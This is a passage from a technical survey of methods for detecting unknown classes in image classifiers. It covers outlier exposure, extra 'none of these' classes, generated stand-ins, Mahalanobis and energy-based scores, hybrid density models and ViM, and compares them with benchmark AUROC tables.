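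The earlier theory covers only part of this gap. Bendale and Boult (2015) proved that zero open space risk after a linear transformation means zero risk in the original space, provided the inputs stay inside a fixed ball. They note that if the transformation drops some dimensions and the risk is small but not zero, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped. The theorem does not apply to deep networks, because they are not linear.

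### False-acceptance bounds for prototype classifiers

Open space risk measures volume, whereas an operator wants to know how many unknown inputs a detector will accept. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, derived a bound on that number for prototype classifiers. Such a classifier assigns each class a point in feature space, its prototype, and trains the network to place examples of the class near it. For an input with features z, the score is

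U(z) = (distance to the nearest prototype) / (average distance to the other prototypes).

The classifier accepts the input if U(z) ≤ θ, for some θ below 1.

The accepted region is bounded for any set of distinct prototypes. Let r be the distance from z to its nearest prototype, and let A be the average distance from that prototype to the others. By the triangle inequality, the average distance from z to the other prototypes is at most r + A, so U(z) is at least r/(r + A). An accepted input must therefore satisfy

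r ≤ θA/(1 − θ).

With θ = 0.2, no accepted input can be further than A/4 from its nearest prototype.

Turning this into an error rate requires an assumption about unknown inputs. Sharma and Mourya rescale all features to the same length, so that only their direction matters, and use C prototypes of equal length that add up to zero. If the features of unknown inputs point evenly in all d dimensions, few of them will point towards a prototype when d is large. The share of unknown inputs that the classifier accepts is then at most

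C·exp(−(d−1)t²/2) + C·δ, with t = (1−θ²)/(1+θ²/(C−1)).

The number δ measures how unevenly the directions of unknown features are spread, and it is zero if the spread is perfectly even. In that case, with eight classes and θ = 0.5, 27 dimensions are enough to keep false acceptances below 1%.

In simulations with four classes, θ = 0.2 and evenly spread unknown features, the classifier accepted fewer unknown inputs in higher dimensions, as expected. It accepted 10.5% of 5,000 unknown inputs in three dimensions, 0.9% in five and none in eight. The bound is loose, at 66% in five dimensions and 17% in eight.

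Real unknown classes are unlikely to satisfy the assumption, because networks reuse the features they learned for known classes. If half of unknown inputs were dogs that a network placed next to its cat prototype, δ would be close to 0.5, and the bound would exceed 100% with any number of dimensions. Estimating δ requires many examples of unknown inputs. Even with 1,500 features drawn from a perfectly even distribution in 16 dimensions, Sharma and Mourya's estimate of δ was 0.044 because of sampling error alone. Multiplied by four classes, that error adds over 17 percentage points to the bound.

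They also tested the score on real images, using a ResNet-18 with eight-dimensional features. The table gives AUROCs. The middle columns use the same network, trained with adjustable prototypes, and the last column uses a network with ordinary training.

| Known and unknown classes | Ratio score U | Best score, same network | Best score, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.639 | 0.826 (nearest neighbours) | 0.871 (ODIN) |
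| 4 from CIFAR-10, 50 from CIFAR-100 | 0.604 | 0.817 (MSP) | 0.861 (ODIN) |
| 80 from CIFAR-100, the other 20 | 0.518 | 0.704 (nearest neighbours) | 0.722 (ODIN) |
| 4 types of blood cell, 4 others | 0.716 | 0.823 (MSP) | 0.871 (MSP) |
| 6 types of colon tissue, 3 others | 0.820 | 0.820 (ratio score) | 0.853 (ratio score) |

The ratio score does much worse than the best alternative in four of the five rows, even with the same features. Sharma and Mourya conclude that the score is useful because it makes the accepted region easy to analyse, and they recommend reporting other scores alongside it.

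The results also show that, on these benchmarks, a bounded region is neither enough nor necessary for good detection. A threshold on the distance to neighbouring training examples bounds the accepted region in feature space, as the ratio score does, yet the two differ by almost 0.19 in the first row. ODIN had the highest AUROC on all three sets of CIFAR photographs but does not bound the region. It uses the largest softmax probability after raising the temperature and slightly altering the input.

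## The view that a classifier needs examples standing in for unknown classes

A boundary around the training data cannot reject an unknown class that lies inside it, and choosing the boundary means guessing where unknown inputs lie. Another approach is to make that guess by choosing examples. The training set contains no samples from q, the distribution of unknown inputs, so the designer adds examples that belong to none of the known classes and trains the classifier to treat them as unknown. Geng and colleagues call these stand-ins "known unknown classes" in their survey. They may be real examples from another dataset or the output of a generative model.

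### An extra class for "none of these"

The simplest way to use stand-ins is to add a class to the K known ones and label every stand-in with it. Object detectors have such a class, usually called "background", for parts of a picture that contain nothing of interest.

Let r(x) be the density of the stand-ins and β their share of the training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the softmax loss is lowest when the extra class has the probability

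u(x) = βr(x) / (βr(x) + (1−β)p(x)).

This is the formula for P(unknown|x) with r in place of q and β in place of π. Dividing u(x) by 1 − u(x) gives the ratio r(x)/p(x) times a constant, so the network learns a likelihood ratio without estimating either density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) learns the ratio with a two-way classifier that separates known inputs from stand-ins. Earlier ratio methods needed one or two generative models, which the paper argues are unnecessary when only the ratio is needed.

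However, the best detector uses q(x)/p(x), while the network has learned r(x)/p(x). For the two-Gaussian example, the table gives the AUROC of a perfectly trained extra class for each combination of stand-ins and unknown class.

| Stand-ins | Wide unknown class | Narrow unknown class |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Narrow | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Half of each | 0.96 | 0.97 |

An extra class trained on the right stand-ins detects unknown inputs as well as any detector can, but with the wrong stand-ins it does worse than guessing. With narrow stand-ins, it classifies an input at 10 as known with near certainty. In the last row, a single mixed set of stand-ins works for both unknown classes. The mix does not need to be even. If only 1% of the stand-ins came from the narrow class and the rest from the wide one, the AUROC for the narrow class would still be about 0.9.

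A real network is trained on limited data, so it can estimate the ratio only where that data includes known inputs or stand-ins, and it extrapolates elsewhere. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks still applies, and the class that gets the highest probability far from the origin need not be the extra one.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, argue that a background class works on most academic datasets because the background in the test images resembles the background in training. They also object that it forces the features of all unknown inputs into one region, however different those inputs are. In contrast, *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) reports that an extra class trained on real images or text from other categories often beats more complicated methods, which have more settings to tune.

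### Training the network to be uncertain

Outlier exposure keeps the K original classes and trains the network to be undecided about the stand-ins. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced it in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), reasoning that images and text are available in enormous quantities and could serve as outliers. For a classifier, the loss is

E_known[−log p(y|x)] + λ · E_stand-in[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x′)],

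where x′ is a stand-in and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when all K classes have probability 1/K.

Suppose the network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks assigns logits of 2, 5 and 1 to a stand-in example, so its probability for "cat" is 0.94. The second term is then 2.40, and its minimum is log 3, or 1.10. Training lowers the cat logit and raises the other two until all three are about equal. In use, the detector rejects inputs whose maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low.

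This also turns out to depend on the ratio r(x)/p(x). If λ = β/(1−β), the loss is lowest when the network gives class k the probability

(1 − u(x)) · p(y=k|x) + u(x)/K,

where u(x) is the same quantity as before. An input that resembles the stand-ins more than the known data gets nearly uniform probabilities. So does an ambiguous known input. In the two-Gaussian example with wide stand-ins, the MSP is 0.5 both at 0, where the known classes overlap, and at 10. An extra class would separate these cases, with a probability of 2% at 0 and practically 100% at 10.

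Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in their review, *Open-world Machine Learning*, that outlier exposure and other popular methods for detecting unknown inputs often make it harder to notice when the classifier has mislabelled a known input. Zhu and others have proposed OpenMix to detect both these mistakes and unknown inputs.

On benchmarks, outlier exposure and an extra class perform almost identically if the scores are comparable. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared them on networks trained on CIFAR-100, and the table gives the AUROCs. In the second column, each input's score is the probability of the extra class alone. In the third, it is the largest probability among the known classes in the same network.

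| Unknown images | Outlier exposure | Extra class, its own probability | Extra class, largest known-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.896 | 0.972 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.755 | 0.610 | 0.753 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.780 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| Average of six datasets | 0.902 | 0.885 | 0.902 |

The probability of the extra class detected house numbers far better than the other two scores did, but it was far worse at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, which look like the known images. The stand-ins were of limited use for these photographs, and much of the detection came from the network's uncertainty about which known class to choose. All three scores reached at least 0.995 on images from OpenImages, which also supplied the stand-ins.

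### Making unknown inputs produce small features

Dhamija and colleagues had proposed the same uniform target shortly before, calling it entropic open-set loss. They also added a term for the features, because they had noticed that unknown inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors than known ones. In an ordinary network trained on MNIST digits, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for characters from Devanagari, a script used for Hindi. Dietterich and Guyer later offered an explanation for this pattern, the familiarity hypothesis.

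Their objectosphere loss exaggerates the difference. If F(x) is the feature vector, the loss adds

λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for a known input, and λ · ‖F(x)‖² for a stand-in.

The extra term penalizes known inputs whose feature vectors are shorter than ξ and stand-ins whose feature vectors have any length above zero. In a network whose last layer has no biases, each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so a feature vector of zero makes all the logits zero and all the class probabilities equal. The uniform target alone does not require a zero vector, because a long vector can also give equal logits if it points in a direction that has no effect on them. A small change to such a vector could make the network confident. With the extra term, the loss for a stand-in has its only minimum at the zero vector.

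An unknown input can share features with a known class as long as it activates them weakly, so the network doesn't have to represent all unknown inputs alike.

Dhamija and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. In the first, the known classes were MNIST digits, the stand-ins were handwritten letters, and the unknown inputs were Devanagari characters. In the second, the known classes were CIFAR-10's, the stand-ins came from half of CIFAR-100's broad categories, and the unknown inputs came from the other half or from SVHN. The table gives the share of known inputs that each network accepted and classified correctly when it accepted 1% of unknown inputs.

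| Training | Devanagari | Unseen half of CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stand-ins | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Extra class | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| Objectosphere loss, score multiplied by feature length | no improvement | 43.3% | 54.5% |

The gains on handwriting are very large, but letters are very good stand-ins for characters from another script. On photographs, even the best method would have to reject or mislabel more than half of the known CIFAR-10 images to keep out 99% of the images from unseen CIFAR-100 classes. Most of that method's advantage comes from including the feature length in the score. On SVHN, the entropic open-set loss did worse than a network trained without stand-ins.

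The objectosphere loss is also harder to use because it requires choosing λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the stand-in classes and tuning on the rest, though this takes more computation.

The method has had some success outside photography. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) used it to identify 20 amino acids from the light they scatter. Compared with the entropic loss, it reduced inconclusive results by 89%, and 0.26% of results on the known amino acids remained inconclusive.

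### Generating the stand-ins

Real examples to stand in for unknown classes may be hard to find, or too different from the known classes to be useful. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) generated examples instead in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*. They assumed that unknown classes share basic properties with known ones, as an unfamiliar Chinese character does with familiar characters, and explicitly excluded objects from other datasets.

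The G-OpenMax method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. Here the generator also receives a class code, a list of numbers with a 1 for the desired class and 0 for the others. Once the generator is trained, the researchers give it mixed codes whose entries still add up to one, such as 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "8". They run the resulting images through an ordinary classifier and keep those it assigns to a class other than the one with the largest weight in the code. They then train a new network with these images as an extra class and apply OpenMax's distance correction to it.

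The selection step is questionable because it can keep images of known classes as examples of an unknown class. A mixture weighted towards "3" may come out as a good 8, and the classifier will then label it 8. The method keeps this image because its label differs from the class with the largest weight.

G-OpenMax improved on OpenMax for MNIST, with six digits known and up to four unknown. It also did better on HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols, with 60 known classes and 35 unknown ones, although poor generated images limited the gain. Neal, Olson and colleagues report in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* that it did not help on natural images. A believable new class is less likely to come from mixing two animals than from mixing two digits, which may well produce something like a new character.

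Neal and colleagues therefore start from a real image x and change it just enough that it no longer belongs to any known class. They train an encoder E, which turns images into short codes, and a generator G, which turns codes back into realistic images. They also train an ordinary classifier with logits f_k. Starting from the code E(x), gradient descent looks for a code z that minimises

‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σₖ exp f_k(G(z))).

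The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second is the negative log probability of an imaginary unknown class whose logit is fixed at zero. It is 5.07 if the logits for the three known classes are 2, 5 and 1, and 0.14 if all three are −3. After a fixed number of steps, the generator decodes z into what they call a counterfactual image. They produce 6,400 of these, label them as the extra class and train a new classifier.

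Searching over the generator's codes restricts the results to images that look real. A search over individual pixels could lower the logits with changes too small to see, leaving a picture of a known class with the wrong label.

The table compares this method's AUROC with that of three others. The G-OpenMax tested is Neal and colleagues' own version, which uses their generator. The first three rows each use a dataset split into six known and four unknown classes. The next two use four known classes from CIFAR-10, and the last uses 20 known classes out of 200.

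| Data | MSP | OpenMax | G-OpenMax variant | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR-10, with 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-10, with 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.819 | 0.827 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.586 |

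Counterfactual images give the best result in every row and did not reduce accuracy on the known classes. But the gain over the MSP is never more than 0.024. On CIFAR-10 the gain is smaller than the variation between splits of the classes, and on Tiny ImageNet every method is close to chance.

A likely reason is that the first classifier determines what counts as unknown. The second term in the formula is low only when the known-class logits are low. Li and colleagues' network gave dogs the features of cats, so it would also give them high cat logits. A search guided by that network would move away from images of dogs, and the new classifier would learn nothing about the unknown class for which it most needed examples.

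### When unknown classes differ from the stand-ins

Li and colleagues consider an extra class the most natural fix for a classifier that cannot label an input "none of these", but they object that the examples in that class must represent the unknown classes the classifier will encounter. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. They then ran it on images from the other 96 classes.

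The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Neither p(x) nor r(x) has any data near a hamster, so the network's output there depends on whichever features it used to tell porcupines from cups; fur would be an obvious candidate.

Li and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the class names with a language model. This method is rough, particularly for "mouse", which can also mean the computer device and so is closely tied to "keyboard". But the pattern agrees with an earlier finding by Dhamija and colleagues. Their digit network remained vulnerable to handwritten letters when trained with CIFAR photographs as stand-ins, whereas training with letters protected it against CIFAR photographs. Stand-ins close to the known classes seem to help more because they force the network to learn finer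 distinctions.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how outlier exposure affects accuracy on known classes under covariate shift. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds for each. TIN-597, a large set of small photographs from ImageNet, stood in for the unknown classes. They tested the networks on two other collections of photographs, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on copies of CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

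In theory, outlier exposure does not change which class is most probable, because the optimal output shrinks all the class probabilities by the same factor and adds the same amount to each. But where u(x) is close to one, the remaining differences between classes are tiny, and small errors in the network can reverse them. This may happen with a blurred photograph of a dog if it looks more like the stand-ins than like the training photographs.

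The choice of stand-ins may have made the loss worse. STL-10 and CINIC-10 both contain ImageNet pictures, as TIN-597 does, so the network could have learned to treat the look of those pictures as a sign of an outlier. That would not explain the loss on damaged CIFAR-10 images. If a designer wants the classifier to cope with new cameras or bad weather, the loss could outweigh the better detection of new classes.

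### Whether broad data can cover the unknown classes

Supporters of stand-ins can reply that nobody would deploy a classifier with only cups and skyscrapers as its extra class, and that most inputs a classifier is likely to receive will resemble some image in a varied set of hundreds of thousands. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* cites several methods in which training on some outliers often helped detect others. The two-Gaussian example also supports the reply, since 1% of the stand-ins was enough to cover the narrow class.

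A recent experiment by Li and colleagues with TIN-597 mostly supported this view. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six datasets with new classes, including photographs of other objects and scenes. It did not help with MNIST digits, which look nothing like the stand-ins. In a related result, networks first trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than other networks with similar accuracy on known classes. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection that includes the ImageNet-OOD classes, so these networks had already been trained on them, though as labelled classes and not as outliers.

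Such benchmarks may not measure detection of unknown classes, because test classes that appear among the stand-ins are no longer unknown. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned set of 300,000 images in their code repository, *outlier exposure*. They say they removed images belonging to the classes of CIFAR, Places and LSUN. When CIFAR supplies the known data, its classes must be removed from the stand-ins, or the network would learn to reject known inputs. Removing the scenes found in Places and LSUN makes tests on those datasets fairer, but a designer who expected users to upload pictures of scenes would want to keep them.

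Auxiliary data cannot cover every unknown distribution, as Zhu and colleagues say, but some applications may not need it to. The designers of a food classifier can collect the selfies and pet photos that users upload by mistake, and later mistakes will probably be similar. Li and colleagues give self-driving cars as the opposite case, where each unknown object may differ from the last.

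## The view that classification and density should be learned together

Stand-ins work well only if a designer can predict the unknown inputs. Without them, a detector depends on what a model learns from the known classes alone. A classifier learns what separates those classes and may ignore everything else, which is why Li and colleagues' network gave dogs the features of cats. A density model of pixels learns far more, but much of it is about texture and background, so the model can assign higher density to house numbers than to its own training photographs. Several researchers have therefore tried to combine the two, hoping that labels will focus the density model on features relevant to class and that modelling the inputs will keep the classifier from discarding the other features.

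### Gaussians fitted to a classifier's features

The simplest combination trains a classifier first and models the density of its features afterwards. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each known class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all of them. If φ(x) is the feature vector of input x, their score is

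M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. In the two-Gaussian example, with x as the feature, the score is −4 at 0, −0.25 at 2.5 and −64 at 10. Like the density, it detects distant inputs but misses the narrow unknown class.

The justification comes from linear discriminant analysis (LDA). If features are Gaussian within each class and share a covariance matrix, then

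log p(φ|c)p(c) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹φ − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log p(c) − ½φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + constant.

The term −½φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The remaining terms form a softmax layer with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and a bias for each class. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax network might be Gaussian too.

This inference is weak because replacing the cancelled term with any other function of φ would give the same softmax. That term also makes the density fall in every direction far from the data, so the score relies on the part of the Gaussian model for which the softmax provides no evidence. Lee and colleagues found that picking the nearest class average was as accurate as the softmax, but accuracy on known classes doesn't test the term either.

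Their full method also changes each input slightly to raise its score, and takes a weighted average of the scores from several layers. Both additions need tuning. The table gives the FPR95 of a ResNet after tuning on 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images, and after tuning with adversarial images (known images altered to fool the network) in place of the unknown ones.

| Known | Unknown | MSP | Mahalanobis, tuned on unknown images | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
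|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 68% | 4% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 55% | 1% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80% | 8% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 81% | 9% | 43% |

The method beats the MSP with or without access to the unknown dataset, but its best results depend on that access. Scores from early layers often worked better than scores from the last one, which fits the complaint that a classifier's final features leave out too much information. However, Lee and colleagues had shrunk the LSUN photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, and early layers may partly respond to traces of the resizing.

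Vendramini, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Opening Deep Neural Networks with Generative Models*, fitted a mixture of eight Gaussians to each class, again using features from several layers of a classifier that had already been trained. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are much closer to the known ones, it was 0.88, the same as the published figure for the MSP.

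### Training the logits to describe the inputs

Another approach changes the training of the classifier itself. The usual loss, −log p(y|x), leaves a classifier free to add any function c(x) to all its logits, and energy scores change with it. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, remove this freedom by treating the logits as a model of inputs and labels together:

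p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z and p(x) = Σₖ exp(f_k(x)) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax, so the class probabilities are the same as before. But log p(x) is now the negative energy minus log Z, and it changes if c(x) does. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) maximises

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the maximum occurs when the negative energy equals the true log density plus a constant. In the two-Gaussian example, this rules out the logits −2x and 2x in favour of those whose negative energy is log p(x).

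Nobody can compute Z for images, so training uses samples instead. Each training update lowers the energy of a training image and raises the energy of an image drawn from the model. The sampler starts from noise or an earlier sample and takes 20 small steps towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. The model therefore generates its own negative examples in regions where its density is too high and that the sampler can reach.

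The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The gradient score is −‖∂log p(x)/∂x‖. Grathwohl and colleagues introduced it because density should change quickly around an input that has high density but lies outside the typical set.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Glow with class labels, density | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
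| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, gradient score | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, MSP | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM does not rank house numbers above photographs by density, a problem that giving Glow the class labels barely reduced. Yet density is the worst of JEM's three scores on every dataset, and an ordinary classifier's MSP beats it on two of the three datasets. Fixing c(x) therefore made the energy meaningful as a density, but not the best detector. The experiment can't show whether the density itself or JEM's estimate of it is at fault, because 20 sampling steps give only rough samples.

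JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for the standard network. Most of that loss came from leaving out batch normalisation, a common training aid, which alone brought accuracy down to 93.6%. Instability was a larger problem, as training regularly diverged and the researchers had to restart it with a lower learning rate or more regularisation. They also couldn't monitor the likelihood, because computing it requires Z.

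### Two models that share an encoder

*Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents OpenHybrid, which models the density of learned features instead of pixels. An encoder turns each image into 512 features, which go to both a classifier and a normalising flow. Training minimises the sum of the classification loss and the flow's negative log density, measured in bits per dimension, and updates the encoder, classifier and flow together. After training, the system rejects an image if the density of its features is below a threshold based on the lowest density in the training set. Otherwise, the classifier labels it.

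Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, use reconstruction error instead of density. They train an encoder and classifier in the usual way, freeze both, and then train a decoder that receives an image's features and a class label. The decoder learns to reproduce the image when the label is right and to produce a training image from another class when the label is wrong. At test time they run the decoder with every known label and reject the image if the smallest reconstruction error is above a threshold.

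The wrong labels stand in for unknown classes, assuming that an unknown image will reconstruct badly under every label, as a known image does under a wrong one. Oza and Patel found that these two kinds of reconstruction error had similar distributions on house numbers. They also tested the method on photographs of faces, with 12 known people and up to 5,705 unknown ones. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the number of unknown people grew, while a version with an ordinary decoder, which never saw a wrong label, quickly got worse. They set the threshold there using the number of unknown classes, which an operator would not know, but a fixed setting did only slightly worse. Each image needs one reconstruction per known class, so the computation grows with the number of known classes.

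Two other methods add class information to a model that represents or reconstructs images. *Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (2020) trains autoencoders so that the features of each class follow a separate Gaussian, whereas Lee and colleagues fitted Gaussians to already fixed features. CROSR, a 2019 method by Yoshihashi and colleagues, trains a classifier and an autoencoder together.

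The table gives AUROCs that Zhang, Li and colleagues reported on the same benchmarks that Neal and colleagues had used for counterfactual images.

| Data | MSP | CROSR | C2AE | OpenHybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.899 | 0.922 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, with 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.962 |
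| CIFAR-10, with 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.905 | 0.937 | 0.955 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.589 | 0.748 | 0.793 |

These results were striking in 2020, especially on CIFAR-10, where the counterfactual-image method had reached only 0.699. OpenHybrid's own designers reported them, and they are best read as a record of what the method achieved at the time. In another of the designers' tests, with all ten CIFAR-10 classes known, OpenHybrid detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.998, so the reversal found with pixel likelihoods did not occur.

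It is less clear that learning the two tasks together produced these gains. C2AE's encoder learns only to classify, yet C2AE beats the jointly trained CROSR in five of the six rows. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested joint training directly by comparing OpenHybrid with a version whose encoder they trained on classification and then froze. Joint training raised the F-measure from 0.791 to 0.865 on CIFAR-10, with similar gains on MNIST and SVHN. But the F-measure depends on the threshold. They added the same fixed margin to the threshold in every case, even though the log densities from the two encoders may be on different scales. Comparing AUROCs would have avoided this problem.

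### What a shared encoder can still discard

Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that OpenHybrid's flow measures the density of the features, not of the image. The encoder can therefore lower the loss without learning anything. If it halves all 512 features, their density rises by a factor of 2⁵¹², or one bit per dimension, and the classifier can double its weights to compensate. In a flow on pixels, the volume term would cancel this gain, but OpenHybrid has no volume term for the encoder.

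The same incentive can remove information that a detector needs. Suppose known images have a property u that separates the classes and a property v that does not, where v follows N(0, 1). An unknown class has the same u as a known class, but its v follows N(4, 1). The density of v alone would detect this class with an AUROC of 0.995, while any score based only on u would be at chance. If the encoder replaces v with v/100, classification is unaffected and the average log density of known features rises by 4.6. A perfect flow could still detect the unknown class from v/100, but shrinking v further always lowers the loss, and scaling it to zero removes the information entirely.

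C2AE is less exposed to this problem because it compares the reconstruction with the original image. If the encoder gives a dog the features of a cat, the decoder may produce an image of a cat, and its difference from the dog can increase the reconstruction error. But the error also includes mistakes in the background, so the method is again affected by some of the detail that learned features were meant to leave out.

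Li and colleagues argue that a density model for detection should describe a coarse version of each input that keeps the attributes that distinguish unknown inputs and ideally nothing else. These attributes depend on what the user counts as unknown, so we cannot tell from known images and their labels whether a given attribute is one of them.

### Does detection need a generative classifier?

Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, put this question in their subtitle and tested it by adding a decoder to an otherwise unchanged model. Their variational model turns an image into a distribution q(z|x) over 60-number codes and classifies from the code. Training maximises

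E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E averages over codes drawn from q(z|x), KL measures how far q(z|x) is from a fixed prior p(z), and β sets the weight of that penalty. The generative version includes log p(x|z), so a decoder must be able to redraw the image from its code. The discriminative version leaves that term out. In the example above, a code that drops v would cost the generative version some accuracy in redrawing the image, provided v is visible in it.

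Both versions predict the label directly from the code instead of applying Bayes' rule to p(x|y), so neither is a generative classifier in the usual sense. Mundt and colleagues computed the score from the distance between an input's code and the average code of each class, rather than from p(x). They converted this distance to a probability with a Weibull fit, much as OpenMax does with logits.

They trained on clothing (Fashion-MNIST), digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), and tested each model on six other datasets, including CIFAR photographs and spoken digits converted to images. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over those six. Dropout sampling repeats the prediction 50 times with random parts of the network switched off.

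| Known data | Ordinary classifier | Variational, no decoder | Variational, with decoder | No decoder, dropout sampling | With decoder, dropout sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 45% | 39% | 9% | 17% | 5% |
| MNIST | 11% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 33% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 5% |

Adding the decoder greatly improved detection on clothing and house numbers and had almost no effect on accuracy for known classes. On digits, it made detection slightly worse for five of the six unknown datasets. Dropout sampling without a decoder achieved much of the same improvement, and it did just as well on house numbers.

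The decoder's benefit also depended on the score used to detect unseen classes. When Mundt and colleagues used the entropy of the class probabilities on the clothing models, adding the decoder made detection worse, raising the share of Japanese characters that the model wrongly accepted from 28% to 44%.

The tests provide little evidence about new classes that resemble the known ones, because every unknown dataset was a separate collection. Some contained no new classes. MNIST and SVHN both show the digits 0 to 9, so a model trained on house numbers arguably should label a handwritten 7 rather than reject it. Without dropout sampling, the decoder raised the share of MNIST digits that this model rejected from 25% to 71%. That increase accounts for about half of the decoder's average improvement on SVHN. Mundt and colleagues call for larger tests.

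### Combining features and logits after training

Calculating a score from both kinds of information in a trained classifier is another way to combine them, and it takes less computation. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that logits contain less information than features. If a network has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any logit. Changes in those directions don't affect classification, but they may reveal an unfamiliar input. However, a feature distance that ignores class doesn't show which class an input resembles.

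Their method, virtual-logit matching (ViM), finds the directions in which the features of the training images vary most. The part of a feature vector that lies outside those directions is its residual r(x). ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra, unknown class:

ViM(x) = exp(α‖r(x)‖) / (exp(α‖r(x)‖) + Σₖ exp(f_k(x))).

The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by the average residual length, which puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. Suppose an average residual gives a logit of 5. An input with class logits of 2, 5 and 1 then scores 0.48 if its residual is average and 0.92 if its residual is 50% longer than average. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r(x)‖ + E(x), which is the energy score plus a penalty for unusual features. It needs no retraining and no examples of unknown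 classes.

On BiT, a large network trained on ImageNet, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909 over four unknown datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. The gain depends on the assumption that unknown inputs either produce weak logits or deviate in directions where known features hardly vary. ViM would not detect dogs, for example, if the network gave them the same features as cats, a known class.

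Li and colleagues tested two combined scores: ViM, and the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis score and the MSP. They found that both helped on Textures, but neither was consistently better than the Mahalanobis distance or the MSP elsewhere. With vision transformers, ViM was about as good as the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-OOD, or worse.

When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose features for the Mahalanobis distance, it beat ViM on all four networks tested, by an especially wide margin on the transformers. The features therefore contained useful information that ViM did not use.

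## When detection of unknown classes is provably possible

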